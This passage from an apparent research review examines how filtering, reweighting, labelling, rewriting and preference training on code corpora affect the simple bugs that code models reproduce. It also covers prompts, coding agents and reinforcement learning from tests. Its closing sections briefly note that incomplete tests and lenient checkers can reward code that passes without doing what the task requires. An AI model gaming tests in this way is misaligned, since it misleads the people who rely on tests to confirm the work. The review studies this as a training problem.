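Filtering can remove some correct code without doing much harm. Improta and colleagues removed 5.8% of their training functions without measurably reducing the model's ability. False alarms do more harm when they remove correct lines that resemble the bug. A filter for off-by-one loops might also remove correct loops that count up to and including `n`, leaving the model with fewer examples of when `<=` is right. If the faulty version is more common than the correct one, false alarms on the correct version also make it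 harder for filtering to change the greedy output.

### Rules, classifiers, judges and tests

Static rules can be very precise. Two members of Improta's team checked 400 Semgrep warnings by hand, with a third settling disagreements, and judged 97.75% of them correct. *Bridging Generation and Training* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 114 papers, reports 96% precision for CyberSecEval, a set of 189 rules for insecure code. CyberSecEval found 79% of the insecure patterns that its rules cover.

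These rules avoid the base-rate problem because the pattern is the fault. A rule against MD5 only has to recognise the call, so it makes few mistakes even when such calls are rare. Wrong variable names have no such pattern, and SpotBugs found only about 12% of the simple bugs in ManySStuBs4J. Karampatsis and Sutton also cite a study in which three analysers, including SpotBugs, located 4.5% of bugs.

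A filter that finds 12% of the bugs can do little to reduce faults in the output, even if it never flags correct code. If programmers get a line wrong in 70 of 100 similar contexts, removing 12% of the faulty cases leaves about 62 faulty and 30 correct. A model that matches these proportions would still be wrong 67% of the time, down from 70%.

Learned classifiers use examples instead of written rules, so they could in principle recognise a name that does not fit. But developers usually train them to judge the general quality of code, and a general quality label does not show whether one operator is wrong. *Arctic-SnowCoder*, for example, describes a classifier that learned to distinguish good code from random code and then selected 50 billion tokens for further pretraining.

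Accuracy figures for classifiers are also easy to misread. DataMan, a model that rates the quality of general text, is about 80% accurate according to He and colleagues. Its developers paid $13,858 for a larger model to label 35,700 documents for its training. For simple bugs, even a much higher accuracy could be worthless, because with one bug per 1,600 lines, a detector that never flagged anything would still classify about 99.94% of lines correctly.

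A filter could also remove lines to which a code model assigns low probability, but it would tend to miss the bugs that models reproduce, because most of those have high probability. Version histories can identify faulty code without a detector, but only where somebody has already fixed the bug.

The newest filters use a language model to judge the code. *Seed-Coder* (2025), from ByteDance, describes one for pretraining data. A large model, DeepSeek-V2-Chat, rated 222,066 files from 0 to 10 for readability, modularity, clarity and reusability. The developers trained a smaller model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to predict these ratings and used it to score the rest of the corpus. They dropped roughly the lowest-scoring 10% of files.

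The instructions to the judge list 15 criteria, and only one is that the code has no syntax or logical errors. The others concern things like comments, naming, repetition and function length. Files that consist mostly of settings or data, or that were generated by a program, score 0.

*Seed-Coder* itself contains a good example of what such a filter might miss. It shows a neatly documented function that should print a description of a temperature:

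```python
if temp < 0 and temp > 1:
    print("Freezing")
...
if temp > 10 and temp < 21:
    print("Very Cold")   # the description asks for "Cold"
```

No number is both below 0 and above 1, so the function never prints "Freezing". *Seed-Coder* uses the file as an example of how human-written rules of thumb can miss logical errors in tidy code. A model judge could miss them too, especially when most of its criteria reward tidiness.

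The small scorer differed from the large model by 0.91 points on average, or by 1.37 points when every score from 0 to 10 counts equally. One wrong operator would therefore have to lower a file's score by more than about a point to stand out from the scorer's ordinary error. These figures measure agreement with the large model's scores, so they don't measure the scorer's precision in detecting real bugs.

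Running the code gives the most direct evidence of faults, because a failed test shows that something is wrong even if nobody has described the bug pattern. He and colleagues note that this method suits generated solutions that come with tests, but not arbitrary files for pretraining. Many such files need missing libraries or data to run. Latendresse and colleagues found that existing tests often miss simple bugs.

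People could check the flags, but it would be slow. An audit of 333 code samples cited by He and colleagues took about 108 person-hours, or roughly 20 minutes per sample. At that pace, checking the 10,494 flags that the hypothetical detector raises per million lines would take about 3,400 hours.

### What filters did in pretraining

In an early experiment, *SantaCoder* (2023) tested whether popular projects make better training data. It compared small models trained on unfiltered Java, JavaScript and Python code with models trained on data selected by different filters. One filter kept only code from repositories with at least five GitHub stars, which removed over 60% of the data.

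The star filter made the models worse. The share of problems that a model solved in at least one of 100 attempts fell by 3% to 6% in all three languages. The gap appeared early in training, which suggests that the smaller amount of data was not the only reason. *OpenCoder* (2024), which describes an open code model and its training data, lists cleaning rules, the removal of duplicates and synthetic data among the model's key ingredients. According to a summary of the paper, selecting by stars may reduce the variety of the data.

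Less variety would show most clearly in a score that allows 100 attempts, because more varied attempts are more likely to include one that works. *SantaCoder* also includes a test that is more relevant to simple bugs. The researchers hid one line of a working function and counted how often the model restored it exactly.

| Filter | Java | JavaScript | Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 61% | 42% |
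| At least five stars | 54% | 57% | 37% |
| Share of comments | 62% | 59% | 44% |
| Stricter removal of near-duplicates | 66% | 57% | 45% |
| Unusual text, such as long strings of symbols | 67% | 65% | 45% |

The star filter lowered this score in every language. The score does not count bugs, because a different line could also have been correct, and the working functions came from Codex rather than programmers. But it provides no evidence that training on code from popular projects helps a model write individual lines more accurately. Popularity is also a weak guide to whether code contains simple bugs, since Karampatsis and Sutton found such bugs in some of the most popular Java projects on GitHub.

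The last filter removed files that the tokenizer splits into unusually many tokens for their length, which were usually of poor quality. It removed only 4% to 5% of the data and improved the score in all three languages. The developers nevertheless chose the comment and near-duplicate filters for their final model, which did no better than the baseline at restoring lines.

*Seed-Coder* compares benchmark scores during pretraining with and without its model judge, as evidence that the filter helps. *DAVINCI-LLM* (Qin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar judge by training two versions of a 3-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens each, one on code that had passed ordinary rules and the other on code that a large model had also scored.

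| Benchmark | Rules only | Rules and model judge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 54.43 | 54.70 | +0.27 |
| EvalPlus | 48.58 | 48.39 | −0.19 |
| MBPP | 42.40 | 45.80 | +3.40 |
| Average | 48.47 | 49.63 | +1.16 |

Qin and colleagues call the gains consistent but modest. Nearly all of the average gain comes from MBPP, a set of basic programming problems, and the change on HumanEval amounts to less than half a problem. Scores did not improve on EvalPlus, which uses many more tests to catch solutions that are only nearly right. They should have improved if the judge had removed the source of subtle mistakes.

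However, the judge removed settings files, files full of data, code with little logic and machine-generated code, and did not screen for subtle mistakes. The small gain on MBPP may mean that a model learns basic programming better when it spends less of its training on the kinds of files that were removed. The experiment did not test the effect of removing code that was well organised but wrong.

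Filters that require valid code have the same limitation. In an experiment described by He and colleagues, Fujii and colleagues continued the pretraining of a model on Python code and kept the amount of training and the other data fixed. Removing samples that failed to compile made the model's programs more correct. Code with a typical simple bug still compiles, so this filter would leave it in place.

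The benefit of a filter may also depend on how long the model is trained. He and colleagues report that removing long files improved models' performance on short tasks when computing power was limited, but the advantage disappeared with more training. A filter that helps in a small trial could therefore make no difference to a full-sized model.

### How much of the evidence is causal?

He et al. began with 2,298 search results and kept 114 papers on the quality of generated code and of training data. They found at least one reported link between a problem in the data and a problem in the output in 67 of the papers. When they counted each combination of problems separately, they found 101 links, 61 of them about correctness.

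Fourteen papers connect incorrect, incomplete or outdated training code with incorrect output. They include very different kinds of work, so their number alone is not strong evidence for the frequency explanation. For example, Jahanshahi and Mockus searched The Stack v2 without training a model. Wang and colleagues studied outdated library calls by testing existing models, whose training data they could not change.

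In their account of these 14 papers, He and colleagues describe three comparisons in which researchers changed the data and measured the effect. Improta and colleagues observed a small fall in syntax errors, and Fujii and colleagues used a compilation filter. In the third comparison, filtering improved a model's performance even though it left 10% fewer examples. None of the three comparisons included a count of simple bugs in the output.

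Filtering can also improve some measures while worsening others. CleanTest, a filter developed by He and colleagues, removed faulty and irrelevant examples from two collections of Java tests. This shortened fine-tuning by 25% on one collection and 10% on the other, and most results improved. In one case, though, the tests StarCoder generated compiled 10.61% less often.

He and colleagues therefore treat most of the links as associations, and warn that successful interventions may be more likely to be published. The number of papers on a link reflects how much attention it has received, and is only weak evidence of how strongly the data affect the output.

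Improta and colleagues have published their data and scripts, so a more direct test would be fairly easy. Someone could count how often each of their two models compares strings with `is`, both in total and as a share of all string comparisons. They could then remove only the functions that use `is` this way from the training set, repeat the fine-tuning, and see whether this bug becomes rarer.

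## Would reweighting, labelling or rewriting work better than removal?

Rewriting training code has improved models more than filtering it. In one experiment with the same model and amount of training, filtering added less than 3 points to a benchmark score, and rewriting added about 14 more. But rewriting changes much more than the bugs, and none of the studies cited here counted simple bugs before and after. Developers can also replace old files with corrected versions, give faulty code less weight, label it, or train directly on bug-fix pairs.

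### One faulty line under each method

In the earlier example, 70 of 100 similar contexts continue with the wrong loop condition, `i <= n`, and 30 with the right one, `i < n`. Suppose a detector flags some of the faulty lines and no correct ones. The table shows how often a model that matched the resulting proportions would make the error when its output is sampled.

| What the developer does with flagged lines | Detector finds 80% | Detector finds 12% |
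|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70% | 70% |
| Deletes them, gives them no weight, or labels them as bad | 32% | 67% |
| Replaces them with the correct version | 14% | 62% |

Deleting, ignoring and labelling have the same effect on this line, because the model imitates only the unflagged cases. (With labels, this assumes that the user asks for good code.) But deleting one line usually means discarding the whole function or file, while ignoring or labelling it keeps the surrounding code.

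Replacement works better than removal because it turns each flagged case into a correct example. It also changes the greedy output with fewer edits. Replacing 21 of the 70 faulty lines puts the correct version in the majority, whereas a filter would have to delete 41.

In this example, the detector's quality matters more than the choice of method. Even perfect replacements would barely help at the 12% that SpotBugs achieved.

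### Replacing old files with corrected ones

Version histories can supply corrected code as well as locate faults. Jahanshahi and Mockus propose replacing the outdated files in The Stack v2 with their successors. Finding these takes little compute because the search needs only the files' Git hashes. Jahanshahi and Mockus would probably apply every update, not just those labelled as fixes, because keywords in commit messages miss some fixes. That would change about 101 million of the 583 million file versions.

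The sampled files with a newer version had almost two successors each on average, presumably because different projects had changed their copies in different ways. A developer would need a rule for choosing between them. A successor may itself be outdated, so the developer would have to keep searching until they found the latest version. Updates can also introduce new bugs, though Jahanshahi and Mockus argue that only a small proportion of fixes do.

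Replacement can also have the same effect as removal. In Al-Kaswan and colleagues' data, about two thirds of the bugs found in The Stack v2 had their fix there too. In those cases, replacing the faulty file with the fixed one would duplicate code already in the corpus, and later deduplication might delete the copy.

Jahanshahi and Mockus did not train a model, so the effect on simple bugs is unknown. The 1,109 pairs for which the corpus contained only the bug would make a good test. StarCoder2-7B assigned lower perplexity to the fix in 44% of them. If someone replaced those files and retrained the model, a clear rise in that share would show that exposure to the bugs had caused part of the model's preference for them.

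### Giving faulty code less weight

Ordinary pretraining counts every token equally. A weighted loss multiplies each token's term by a weight, w:

```
loss = -(sum of w × log p(token | preceding tokens)) / (sum of w)
```

Suppose a share q of the cases in one context is faulty. If faulty cases have weight w and correct ones have weight 1, the loss depends on the probability p of the faulty token as follows, apart from a constant factor:

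```
L(p) = -w q log p - (1 - q) log(1 - p)
lowest at p = w q / (w q + 1 - q)
```

With q = 0.7 and w = 1, the loss is lowest at p = 0.7, where the pulls towards `<=` and `<` balance. Cutting w to 0.25 makes the pull towards `<=` a quarter as strong, so training lowers p until the two balance again at 0.37. A weight of 0.5 would give p = 0.54. Once w falls below about 0.43, greedy decoding switches to the correct operator. A weight of w has the same effect on this line as deleting a share 1 − w of the faulty cases.

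Developers can also give good code more weight by repeating it. If the 30 correct cases appeared three times each, the error rate would fall from 70% to 44%. *Arctic-SnowCoder* describes using a classifier to rank the files in a corpus so that further training can repeat the best ones. Repeating a file also repeats any bugs in it. Jahanshahi and Mockus suggest favouring files that programmers have revised moderately or heavily, which they expect to contain fewer bugs, but they did not test this on a model.

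A false alarm wastes much less training data if it lowers the weight of a single line instead of removing the whole file. The hypothetical detector in the previous section wrongly flagged 1% of correct lines, which was enough to remove 88% of all 200-line files. Ignoring only the flagged lines would lose about 1% of the training signal. However, the ignored lines would still be in the model's context, so it could learn how programmers continue after a mistake.

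Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, tested a weighted loss on Python code. They trained models with 124 million parameters on 1.5 million Python files and scored each line by its violations of PEP 8, the Python style guide, which covers matters such as spacing. They multiplied each line's loss by a weight that shrank as violations became denser:

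```
weight = exp(-(violations per character) / β)
```

Across the paper's three tasks, which also covered offensive text and personal information, this method improved the models' output only slightly and considerably reduced their general ability. For Python, however, the researchers tried other settings before choosing a β of 10, which gives a 40-character line with one violation a weight of about 0.998. Training was therefore almost the same as usual, and the poor result is weak evidence of what would happen if faulty lines had a weight near zero.

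### Labelling faulty code

The same researchers had more success with labels. Conditional training puts a "good" or "bad" marker before each line of the training data, so the model learns which kind of code follows each marker. During generation, a program supplies the "good" marker and prevents the model from producing the "bad" one. For Python, a line counted as good only if it had no style violations.

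On offensive text, labelling lowered the average toxicity score from 0.0141 to 0.0011. It also reduced Python style violations, but filtering reduced them further. The evidence on ability is mixed. Filtering made the output less like Codex's than labelling did. On HumanEval, however, filtering was the only method that matched ordinary training when a model had 100 attempts per problem, and labelling did no better than filtering or the weighted losses. Neither measure is conclusive, because the comparison with Codex favours models trained in the ordinary way, as Codex was, and models this small solve few HumanEval problems.

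Labels worked better when training used them from the start. On the task of avoiding personal information, the error score was 0.0013 with labels throughout, 0.0018 when they began halfway through training, and 0.0023 when they covered only the last tenth. The main extra computation is running a classifier over the corpus, which Korbak and colleagues consider small compared with pretraining.

A "good" marker may not counteract a bad prompt. When Korbak and colleagues searched for prompts that led to poor style, they found a row of assignments without spaces, beginning `A=1;B=2;C=3`. The prompt and the labelled model's completion together averaged 0.71 violations per character, so the model had probably continued in the same style. Coding assistants usually continue existing code, which may contain style violations and bugs.

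Applying this method to simple bugs would also require different labels, because a wrong variable name, unlike a missing space, often cannot be identified from the line alone. Developers could use version histories to label lines that a programmer later corrected, but lines with undiscovered bugs would still be labelled "good".

Later research on labels has mostly asked whether they make training more efficient. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) traces the idea to CTRL, a model trained on documents marked with codes for their source. *Beyond URLs* (2025) reports that placing detailed information before each document let a model match the results of 100 billion training tokens with 60 billion. Detailed quality scores seemed to help, but coarse labels made no noticeable difference. This doesn't contradict the results on toxicity, because a coarse label can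 still let users choose between kinds of output even if it doesn't speed up training.

*When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) points out that it is less clear what happens when users leave the labels out. Labelling is at least practical at large scale. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report on a recent large model, describes labelling every training example by content type, language, domain and source, but does not list code quality among the labels. None of this work measured simple bugs.

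### Rewriting the corpus

Fujii, Tajima and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting Pre-Training Data Boosts LLM Performance in Math and Code*, built a dataset called SwallowCode by filtering and rewriting Python files from The Stack v2. They first removed files that did not compile or scored below 7 out of 10 on pylint, a tool that checks code against coding standards. Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion parameters, then rewrote the remaining files in two stages. The first stage improved names, comments and structure. The second made each program work on its own, replaced slow algorithms and turned trivial programs into more instructive ones.

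To compare the steps, they continued pretraining an 8-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens each time and changed only the code in the training data, which made up 16% of it. The scores below are the percentage of problems solved on the first attempt. HumanEval+ has the same problems as HumanEval but more tests.

| Code in the training data | HumanEval | HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 36.9 | 31.4 |
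| Files that compile | 37.9 | 31.1 |
| Files that also pass the pylint threshold | 39.5 | 33.2 |
| Of those, files that a large model scored 6 or higher | 39.5 | 34.0 |
| Files above the pylint threshold, after the first rewriting stage | 48.6 | 41.1 |
| Equal parts rewritten and not rewritten | 41.2 | 35.7 |

The second rewriting stage added another 5 to 6 points, while adding a model judge to the filters gained less than a point. Mixing rewritten and original code in equal parts kept only about a fifth of the first stage's gain on HumanEval and a third on HumanEval+. If that result holds generally, rewriting half a corpus may bring much less than half the benefit.

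The first stage took about 23,700 hours of computing on H100 chips, 15 times as much as one of the training runs. Scoring the same files with the large model took nearly as long, about 19,500 hours, and helped far less than rewriting them. Fujii and colleagues note that others can reuse the rewritten data, which spreads the computing across more projects.

Rewriting also had a side effect that supports the frequency explanation. The model used the naming style that was common in its training data, even where the task required a different one. Scores on MBPP fell by about 10 points after the first stage. Some MBPP tests call functions with unusual names, such as `is_Power_Of_Two`. The rewritten corpus used Python's standard lower-case names, and the model trained on it did the same, so those calls failed.

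Whether SwallowCode reduced bugs is much less clear. The second-stage instructions specified code without errors, so the large model may have corrected some bugs. But the rewritten programs also resemble HumanEval problems, which involve short, self-contained functions with written descriptions. Training on these programs may also give the smaller model some of the larger one's knowledge. Either could explain the higher scores without any change in the number of simple bugs.

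The rewriter can also introduce errors. Every file compiled before rewriting, but 0.73% of a sample failed to compile after the first stage and 0.46% after the second. Code with a wrong operator would usually still compile, so these figures would not include it.

Whether rewriting fixes a bug depends partly on how much the rewriter is allowed to change. Qin and colleagues distinguish refinement, which must preserve the original's meaning, from deeper processing that adds information. A faithful refinement of the JCommon function would have clearer comments but still compare `p1` with itself. A rewriter allowed to change behaviour could correct the function, but it could also break one that already works.

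### Training on code without smells

Code smells are signs of poor design, such as very long parameter lists, that don't necessarily make a program wrong. *Investigating The Smells of LLM Generated Code* (2025) reports that smells in generated code correlate strongly with those in human-written code, and suggests that the training data are the cause. Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Clean Code, Better Models*, tested this on a dataset of about 450,000 Python functions. They had DeepSeek-Coder-V2 edit only the places where a static analyser had found smells, and instructed it to preserve what the code did. This reduced the number of smells in the dataset from 203,180 to 17,075.

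They then fine-tuned three models on the original functions and on the cleaned ones, and had each write 1,000 functions from descriptions. The last column counts self-assignments such as `addr = addr`. Of the smells, these are the closest to a simple bug, because the programmer may have meant a different variable on one side, though many are just redundant.

| Model | Training | All smells | Self-assignments |
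|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | None | 152 | 1 |
| | Original code | 159 | 8 |
| | Cleaned code | 62 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | None | 137 | 3 |
| | Original code | 167 | 11 |
| | Cleaned code | 34 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | None | 126 | 0 |
| | Original code | 154 | 1 |
| | Cleaned code | 26 | 0 |

The self-assignments fit the frequency explanation because they increased after training on the original code and disappeared after training on the cleaned code. But the counts are small, and the models may have written self-assignments more often than programmers did. The analyser found 458 in the original dataset, about one per 1,000 functions, while two of the models wrote 8 and 11 per 1,000. That comparison is uncertain because Xue and colleagues also report 64 self-assignments in a random sample of 1,272 functions, which is hard to reconcile with 458 in the whole dataset.

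A second test is more relevant to simple bugs in general. The researchers hid one line in each of 1,000 functions, had the models fill it in, and ran the project's tests. Qwen's completions passed in 81.6% of cases before fine-tuning, 78.7% after training on the original code, and 88.3% after training on the cleaned code. Training on the cleaned code instead of the original thus reduced Qwen's failures by almost half. The other two models also did worst after training on the original code and best after training on the cleaned code. This is good evidence that rewritten training data can reduce mistakes in single lines, though not necessarily in the lines that programmers tend to get wrong. A strong model made the edits, so the improvement may come partly from imitating that model.

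Cleaning also changed how some programs behaved. In 50 projects with working tests, 91.3% of the edits passed the tests. Most of the 1,397 failures came from renaming, perhaps because other parts of the project still used the old names. In a corpus of separate functions, mismatched names would matter less than a wrong calculation. Another 213 failures came from attempts to simplify complicated code, where a real change in logic is more likely.

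### Training directly on bug-fix pairs

Preference training gives a model two versions and raises the probability of the better one relative to the other. A common method is direct preference optimisation (DPO). For a bug-fix pair, its loss is:

```
loss = -log sigmoid(b × [log(p(fix) / p0(fix)) - log(p(bug) / p0(bug))])
```

Here p0 is the model's probability before this training, b is a constant, and the sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Suppose the model starts with probabilities of 0.7 for the buggy `<=` and 0.3 for the correct `<`, and b is 0.1. The loss starts at 0.69. If training moves the probabilities to 0.1 and 0.9, the loss falls to 0.55, and it keeps falling as the bug becomes less likely. Next-token prediction would have stopped at the 70:30 split in the corpus. Preference training can therefore teach a model to write the rarer version, because each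 pair is labelled to show which version is correct.

The simplest way to train against faulty code is to lower the probability of everything in it. Korbak and colleagues tried this with lines that broke the style guide. The method improved style only slightly and gave the lowest HumanEval scores of the methods they tested. In the faulty JCommon line, it would penalise `getPathIterator`, which is correct, along with the wrong digit.

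Newer methods concentrate training on the tokens that differ between a faulty program and a better version of it. *Teaching Your Models to Understand Code via Focal Preference Alignment* (2025) takes its pairs from successive drafts of a program that finally passes its tests. It uses a modified DPO that targets the segment that changed, and reports clear gains on general coding benchmarks. *FGIT* (2025) does something similar in supervised fine-tuning, giving extra weight to the parts that distinguish a correct program from an incorrect one. *Enhancing the Non-Functional Quality Compliance of LLM-Generated Code through Quality-Aware Preference Learning* (2025) applies the idea to quality faults other than wrong results, and reduces a token's extra weight as the model learns to prefer the repaired version.

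The first two methods deal with ordinary errors, so they are more relevant to simple bugs than the research on style is. But a benchmark score combines many kinds of error and doesn't show which ones became rarer. For a direct test, researchers could take pairs of buggy and fixed code from the single-statement fixes in TSSB-3M, train on some projects and measure the bug-to-fix ratio on others. They would have to remove mislabelled pairs first, because preference training on them would teach the model to avoid code that was never wrong.

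### Should a corpus keep some faulty code?

A model that has never seen a bug might be worse at finding and repairing bugs in its users' programs, because buggy code would be unfamiliar to it. Korbak and colleagues make a related argument for keeping undesirable text in pretraining data generally, while discouraging the model from imitating it, because removing the text can make a model less capable and less robust. Jahanshahi and Mockus add that the fixes in version histories could be used to train models that specialise in correcting code, which requires keeping the faulty versions too.

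*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides experimental support from ordinary text. The researchers trained models with about a billion parameters on different proportions of toxic and clean text. Before any suppression, models trained on more toxic text produced more toxic output, but their internal representations of toxicity were easier to separate from other features. Methods that suppress toxicity while the model is running then worked better on these models, which ended up with a better balance between low toxicity and general ability.

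The result may not hold for code. Toxic passages share vocabulary and tone, so a model can learn toxicity as a single feature. The wrong variable in JCommon and the wrong operator in a loop share little except that each conflicts with its program's purpose. Li and colleagues also needed a separate step to suppress the toxicity. Without that step, the extra toxic data made the output worse.

Training on cleaner code might instead help a model find bugs, because it should give faulty lines a lower probability, which would make them stand out more. Repair may be different, because the model has to work out what a program was meant to do while reading code that does something else. Xue and colleagues' cleaned data improved the completion of working programs, but that test did not include finding or repairing bugs.

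None of the studies cited here compared how well models trained with and without buggy code repair bugs. Such a study could train a model on each of three otherwise identical corpora: one with known bugs removed, one with them labelled, and one with each bug placed next to its fix. Researchers would then measure how often each model writes new bugs and how often it repairs existing ones. If the model trained without the known bugs wrote the fewest bugs but also repaired the fewest, the best corpus would depend on whether the assistant is mainly for writing code or repairing it.

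## Do context, later training and testing outweigh the corpus?

A code model's bug rate can change greatly without any change to its pretraining data. Adding one comment to the prompt nearly halved Codex's ratio of known bugs to fixes. In a 2026 test of coding agents, one agent's share of safe solutions fell by more than half when related code elsewhere in the project was made unsafe. Reinforcement learning can also lead a model to favour a correct line that is rare in the corpus, but only if the tests used in training execute that line.

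The evidence comes from two kinds of tool. Inline completion suggests the next line or few lines while a programmer types, usually without running any code, while an agent can test and revise its work. Nearly all counts of simple bugs come from inline completion by older or smaller models, whereas most evidence on the strongest current models comes from agents and concerns security flaws.

### One comment in the prompt

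Jesse and colleagues repeated their test of 16,899 simple bugs with a comment added just above the missing line. A separate model, CodeTrans, generated each comment from the corrected line and two neighbouring statements. In another run, they had CodeTrans generate the comments from the faulty line instead, to imitate a programmer who had misunderstood the task.

| Model | Comment | Bug | Fix | Neither | Bug-to-fix ratio |
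|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex Davinci | None | 4,452 | 2,267 | 10,180 | 1.96 |
| | From the corrected line | 5,329 | 5,149 | 6,421 | 1.03 |
| | From the faulty line | 6,072 | 3,880 | 6,947 | 1.56 |
| CodeGen 16B | None | 4,299 | 3,296 | 9,304 | 1.30 |
| | From the corrected line | 3,540 | 3,215 | 10,144 | 1.10 |
| | From the faulty line | 4,204 | 2,738 | 9,957 | 1.54 |

Davinci's ratio fell to 1.03 because it wrote 2,882 more fixes, but it also wrote 877 more of the known bugs, so a programmer using it would have received more of those bugs than before. A comment describes roughly what the next statement does, which makes the model less likely to write something else there, such as a log message. More completions then match one of the two known versions.

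The comments from the corrected lines may have revealed part of the fix. However, Davinci also produced 1,613 more fixes with comments that CodeTrans had generated from the faulty lines without access to the fix. More than half of the improvement in fixes could therefore come from having any relevant comment. CodeGen did not benefit, and its ratio was worse with a misleading comment than with none.

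These results fit conditional frequency well, because a comment changes the context the model continues. In the JCommon function, `p1` may be a common continuation after the line that creates `iterator1`, but it should be much rarer after a comment about the second path. The same corpus can therefore support different predictions, depending on the prompt.

Jesse and colleagues suggest another mechanism, that comments lead Codex to draw on well-documented and therefore more reliable code. Their experiment can't separate this effect from the effect of the information in the comment. A well-written comment about an unrelated part of the program would help separate them, because it would make the file look carefully documented without giving any information about the missing line.

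When the prompt gave Codex both the bug and its fix, Davinci wrote 6,055 fixes, more than with any comment, but also 6,565 bugs. Showing a model a mistake can make the mistake more likely, even when the prompt also includes the correction.

### Faulty code before the gap

OpenAI's original paper on Codex, *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), reports that subtle bugs in a prompt led the model to write worse code than it was capable of. This shortfall persisted when the prompt also asked for correct code, and it grew with model size. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) points out that larger models still wrote more correct code overall. It attributes the growing shortfall to imitation, because buggy code in the corpus is probably often followed by more buggy code.

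*Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* measured a much larger drop, but imitation probably explains little of it. The researchers changed one operator in a working program to its opposite, such as `+` to `-`, and cut the program off after that line. CodeGen-2B completed 54.9% of the programs correctly from the original beginning, 3.1% from the altered one, and 9.3% from the task description alone. Its most common completions often stayed the same after the change, so it was mostly writing sensible code that suited the original beginning but not the altered one. When another model first rewrote the most suspicious line, the success rate rose to 24.9%.

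A mistake in a comment cannot break the program, so it gives a cleaner test. In *Comment Traps*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) cut a faulty piece of code out of each of 1,000 Python files, turned it into a comment and put it back near the gap. They asked GitHub Copilot and Cursor, running GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to fill the gap. The assistants produced more defects than they did with random commented-out code or none. They often reproduced the defect even when half of the commented-out text was missing, and instructions to ignore it reduced defects by at most 21.84%. But the comment contained the missing code, so restoring it was a reasonable guess at what the programmer wanted.

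Faulty code can also mislead a model asked to change it. *Coding in a Bubble?* (2026) tested GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 on adapting code from one program to another. When the code contained parts that did not fit its new surroundings, GPT-4o succeeded in 53% of cases, compared with 69% when it wrote those parts from scratch. When the problem was a wrong identifier, the most common kind of simple bug in Java, GPT-4o's success rate fell from 84% to 67%.

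### What current agents copy

Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, tested whether frontier agents copy flaws from elsewhere in a project. In real C and C++ projects, they removed code at 20 places where a programmer had once made a memory-safety mistake, and asked agents to write it again. Each project also contained similar code elsewhere, which was safe in one version of the project and had the same kind of flaw in the other.

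One of the flaws was a missing bounds check: the code did not check whether it was about to read or write outside its allocated memory. This resembles the simple-bug template for a missing condition. A solution counted as secure if the project compiled and did not crash on an input known to trigger the original flaw.

GPT-5.6 Sol wrote secure code in 91% of attempts when similar code already in the project was safe, but in only 42% when that code was flawed. The average gap for five agents, including ones using Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, was 35 percentage points. The model, its training and the task were the same in both conditions, so the existing code caused the difference.

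Instructions changed the gap between results beside safe code and beside flawed code but did not close it. Asking the agents to follow the project's style widened the gap for all five. With a one-sentence reminder to follow good security practice, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 100% beside safe code and 68% beside flawed code. Current agents can therefore do very well on code that programmers once got wrong, but their results depend heavily on what they read first.

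In a second experiment, Sun and colleagues had agents write web applications in a folder next to finished ones that the new application did not need. Flawed neighbouring applications lowered the share of correct and secure new applications by 3.4 points on average, and safe ones raised it by 4.4. Neighbouring applications whose flaws could not occur in the new one had only small and inconsistent effects. This suggests that agents copy particular patterns that fit the task, and counts against the idea that they detect a careless project and become careless themselves.

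Simple bugs may spread less easily than these flaws. A missing check that recurs across a project can look like a convention, but a single wrong variable name usually doesn't. Sun and colleagues also chose places where there was a suitable pattern to copy, so the 35-point gap is not an estimate for ordinary code.

### Rewarding code that passes its tests

Reinforcement learning from tests rewards working code, however rare that code is in the corpus. *DéjàQ* (2026) gives a standard form of the objective, in which the reward is 1 for a program that passes and 0 for one that fails. A penalty discourages the model from moving too far from its starting probabilities, p0:

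```
maximise:  average reward - β × distance from p0
optimum:   p(program) is proportional to p0(program) × exp(reward / β)
```

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of log(p / p0) over the programs the model writes. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. Setting the derivative of the first line to zero, while keeping the probabilities summing to 1, gives the second line.

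Suppose a model starts with the corpus's 70:30 split between the faulty loop condition `i <= n` and the correct `i < n`, and the rest of the program is right. The faulty loop crashes in any test that runs it, so only the correct version earns a reward. With β at 0.5, the reward multiplies the weight of the correct version by about 7.4, and the probability of the bug falls from 70% to 24%. With β at 0.1, it falls to about 0.01%, even though the corpus has not changed.

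The starting frequency still affects how easily this happens. Many training programs compare a group of attempts at the same task. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual calculation, which subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight attempts pass, each pass scores +1.73 and each failure scores −0.58. If all eight fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

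If a model writes the correct version only once in 1,000 attempts, fewer than 1% of such groups will contain it. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) makes the same point about whole programs and gives it as a reason for starting from a capable model. Pretraining therefore has to get the model to write the correct line at least occasionally before tests can reward it.

### When the tests miss the faulty line

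The JCommon bug could survive this training. When a test compares two identical triangles, the function correctly returns "true" even if it compares `p1` with itself. Only a test with two different shapes would expose the mistake. Without one, `p1` and `p2` receive the same reward, so the formula multiplies both probabilities by the same amount and leaves their ratio as it was after pretraining. If training omits the penalty, the ratio could drift in either direction.

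The reward normally applies to the whole program, so rewarding a program that passes its tests can also make a faulty line more probable if the tests don't check that line. *TritonRL* (2025) notes that unit tests often miss edge cases, so models can be rewarded for code that does not do what the task requires.

Egashira and colleagues trained two small models on arithmetic and added errors to an otherwise perfect checker. Random errors slowed learning but had little effect on the final result. When the checker instead accepted any answer close enough to the right one, the models stopped improving well short of the normal level. After about 50 steps, the checker was accepting nearly every wrong answer, so the models had almost nothing to learn from.

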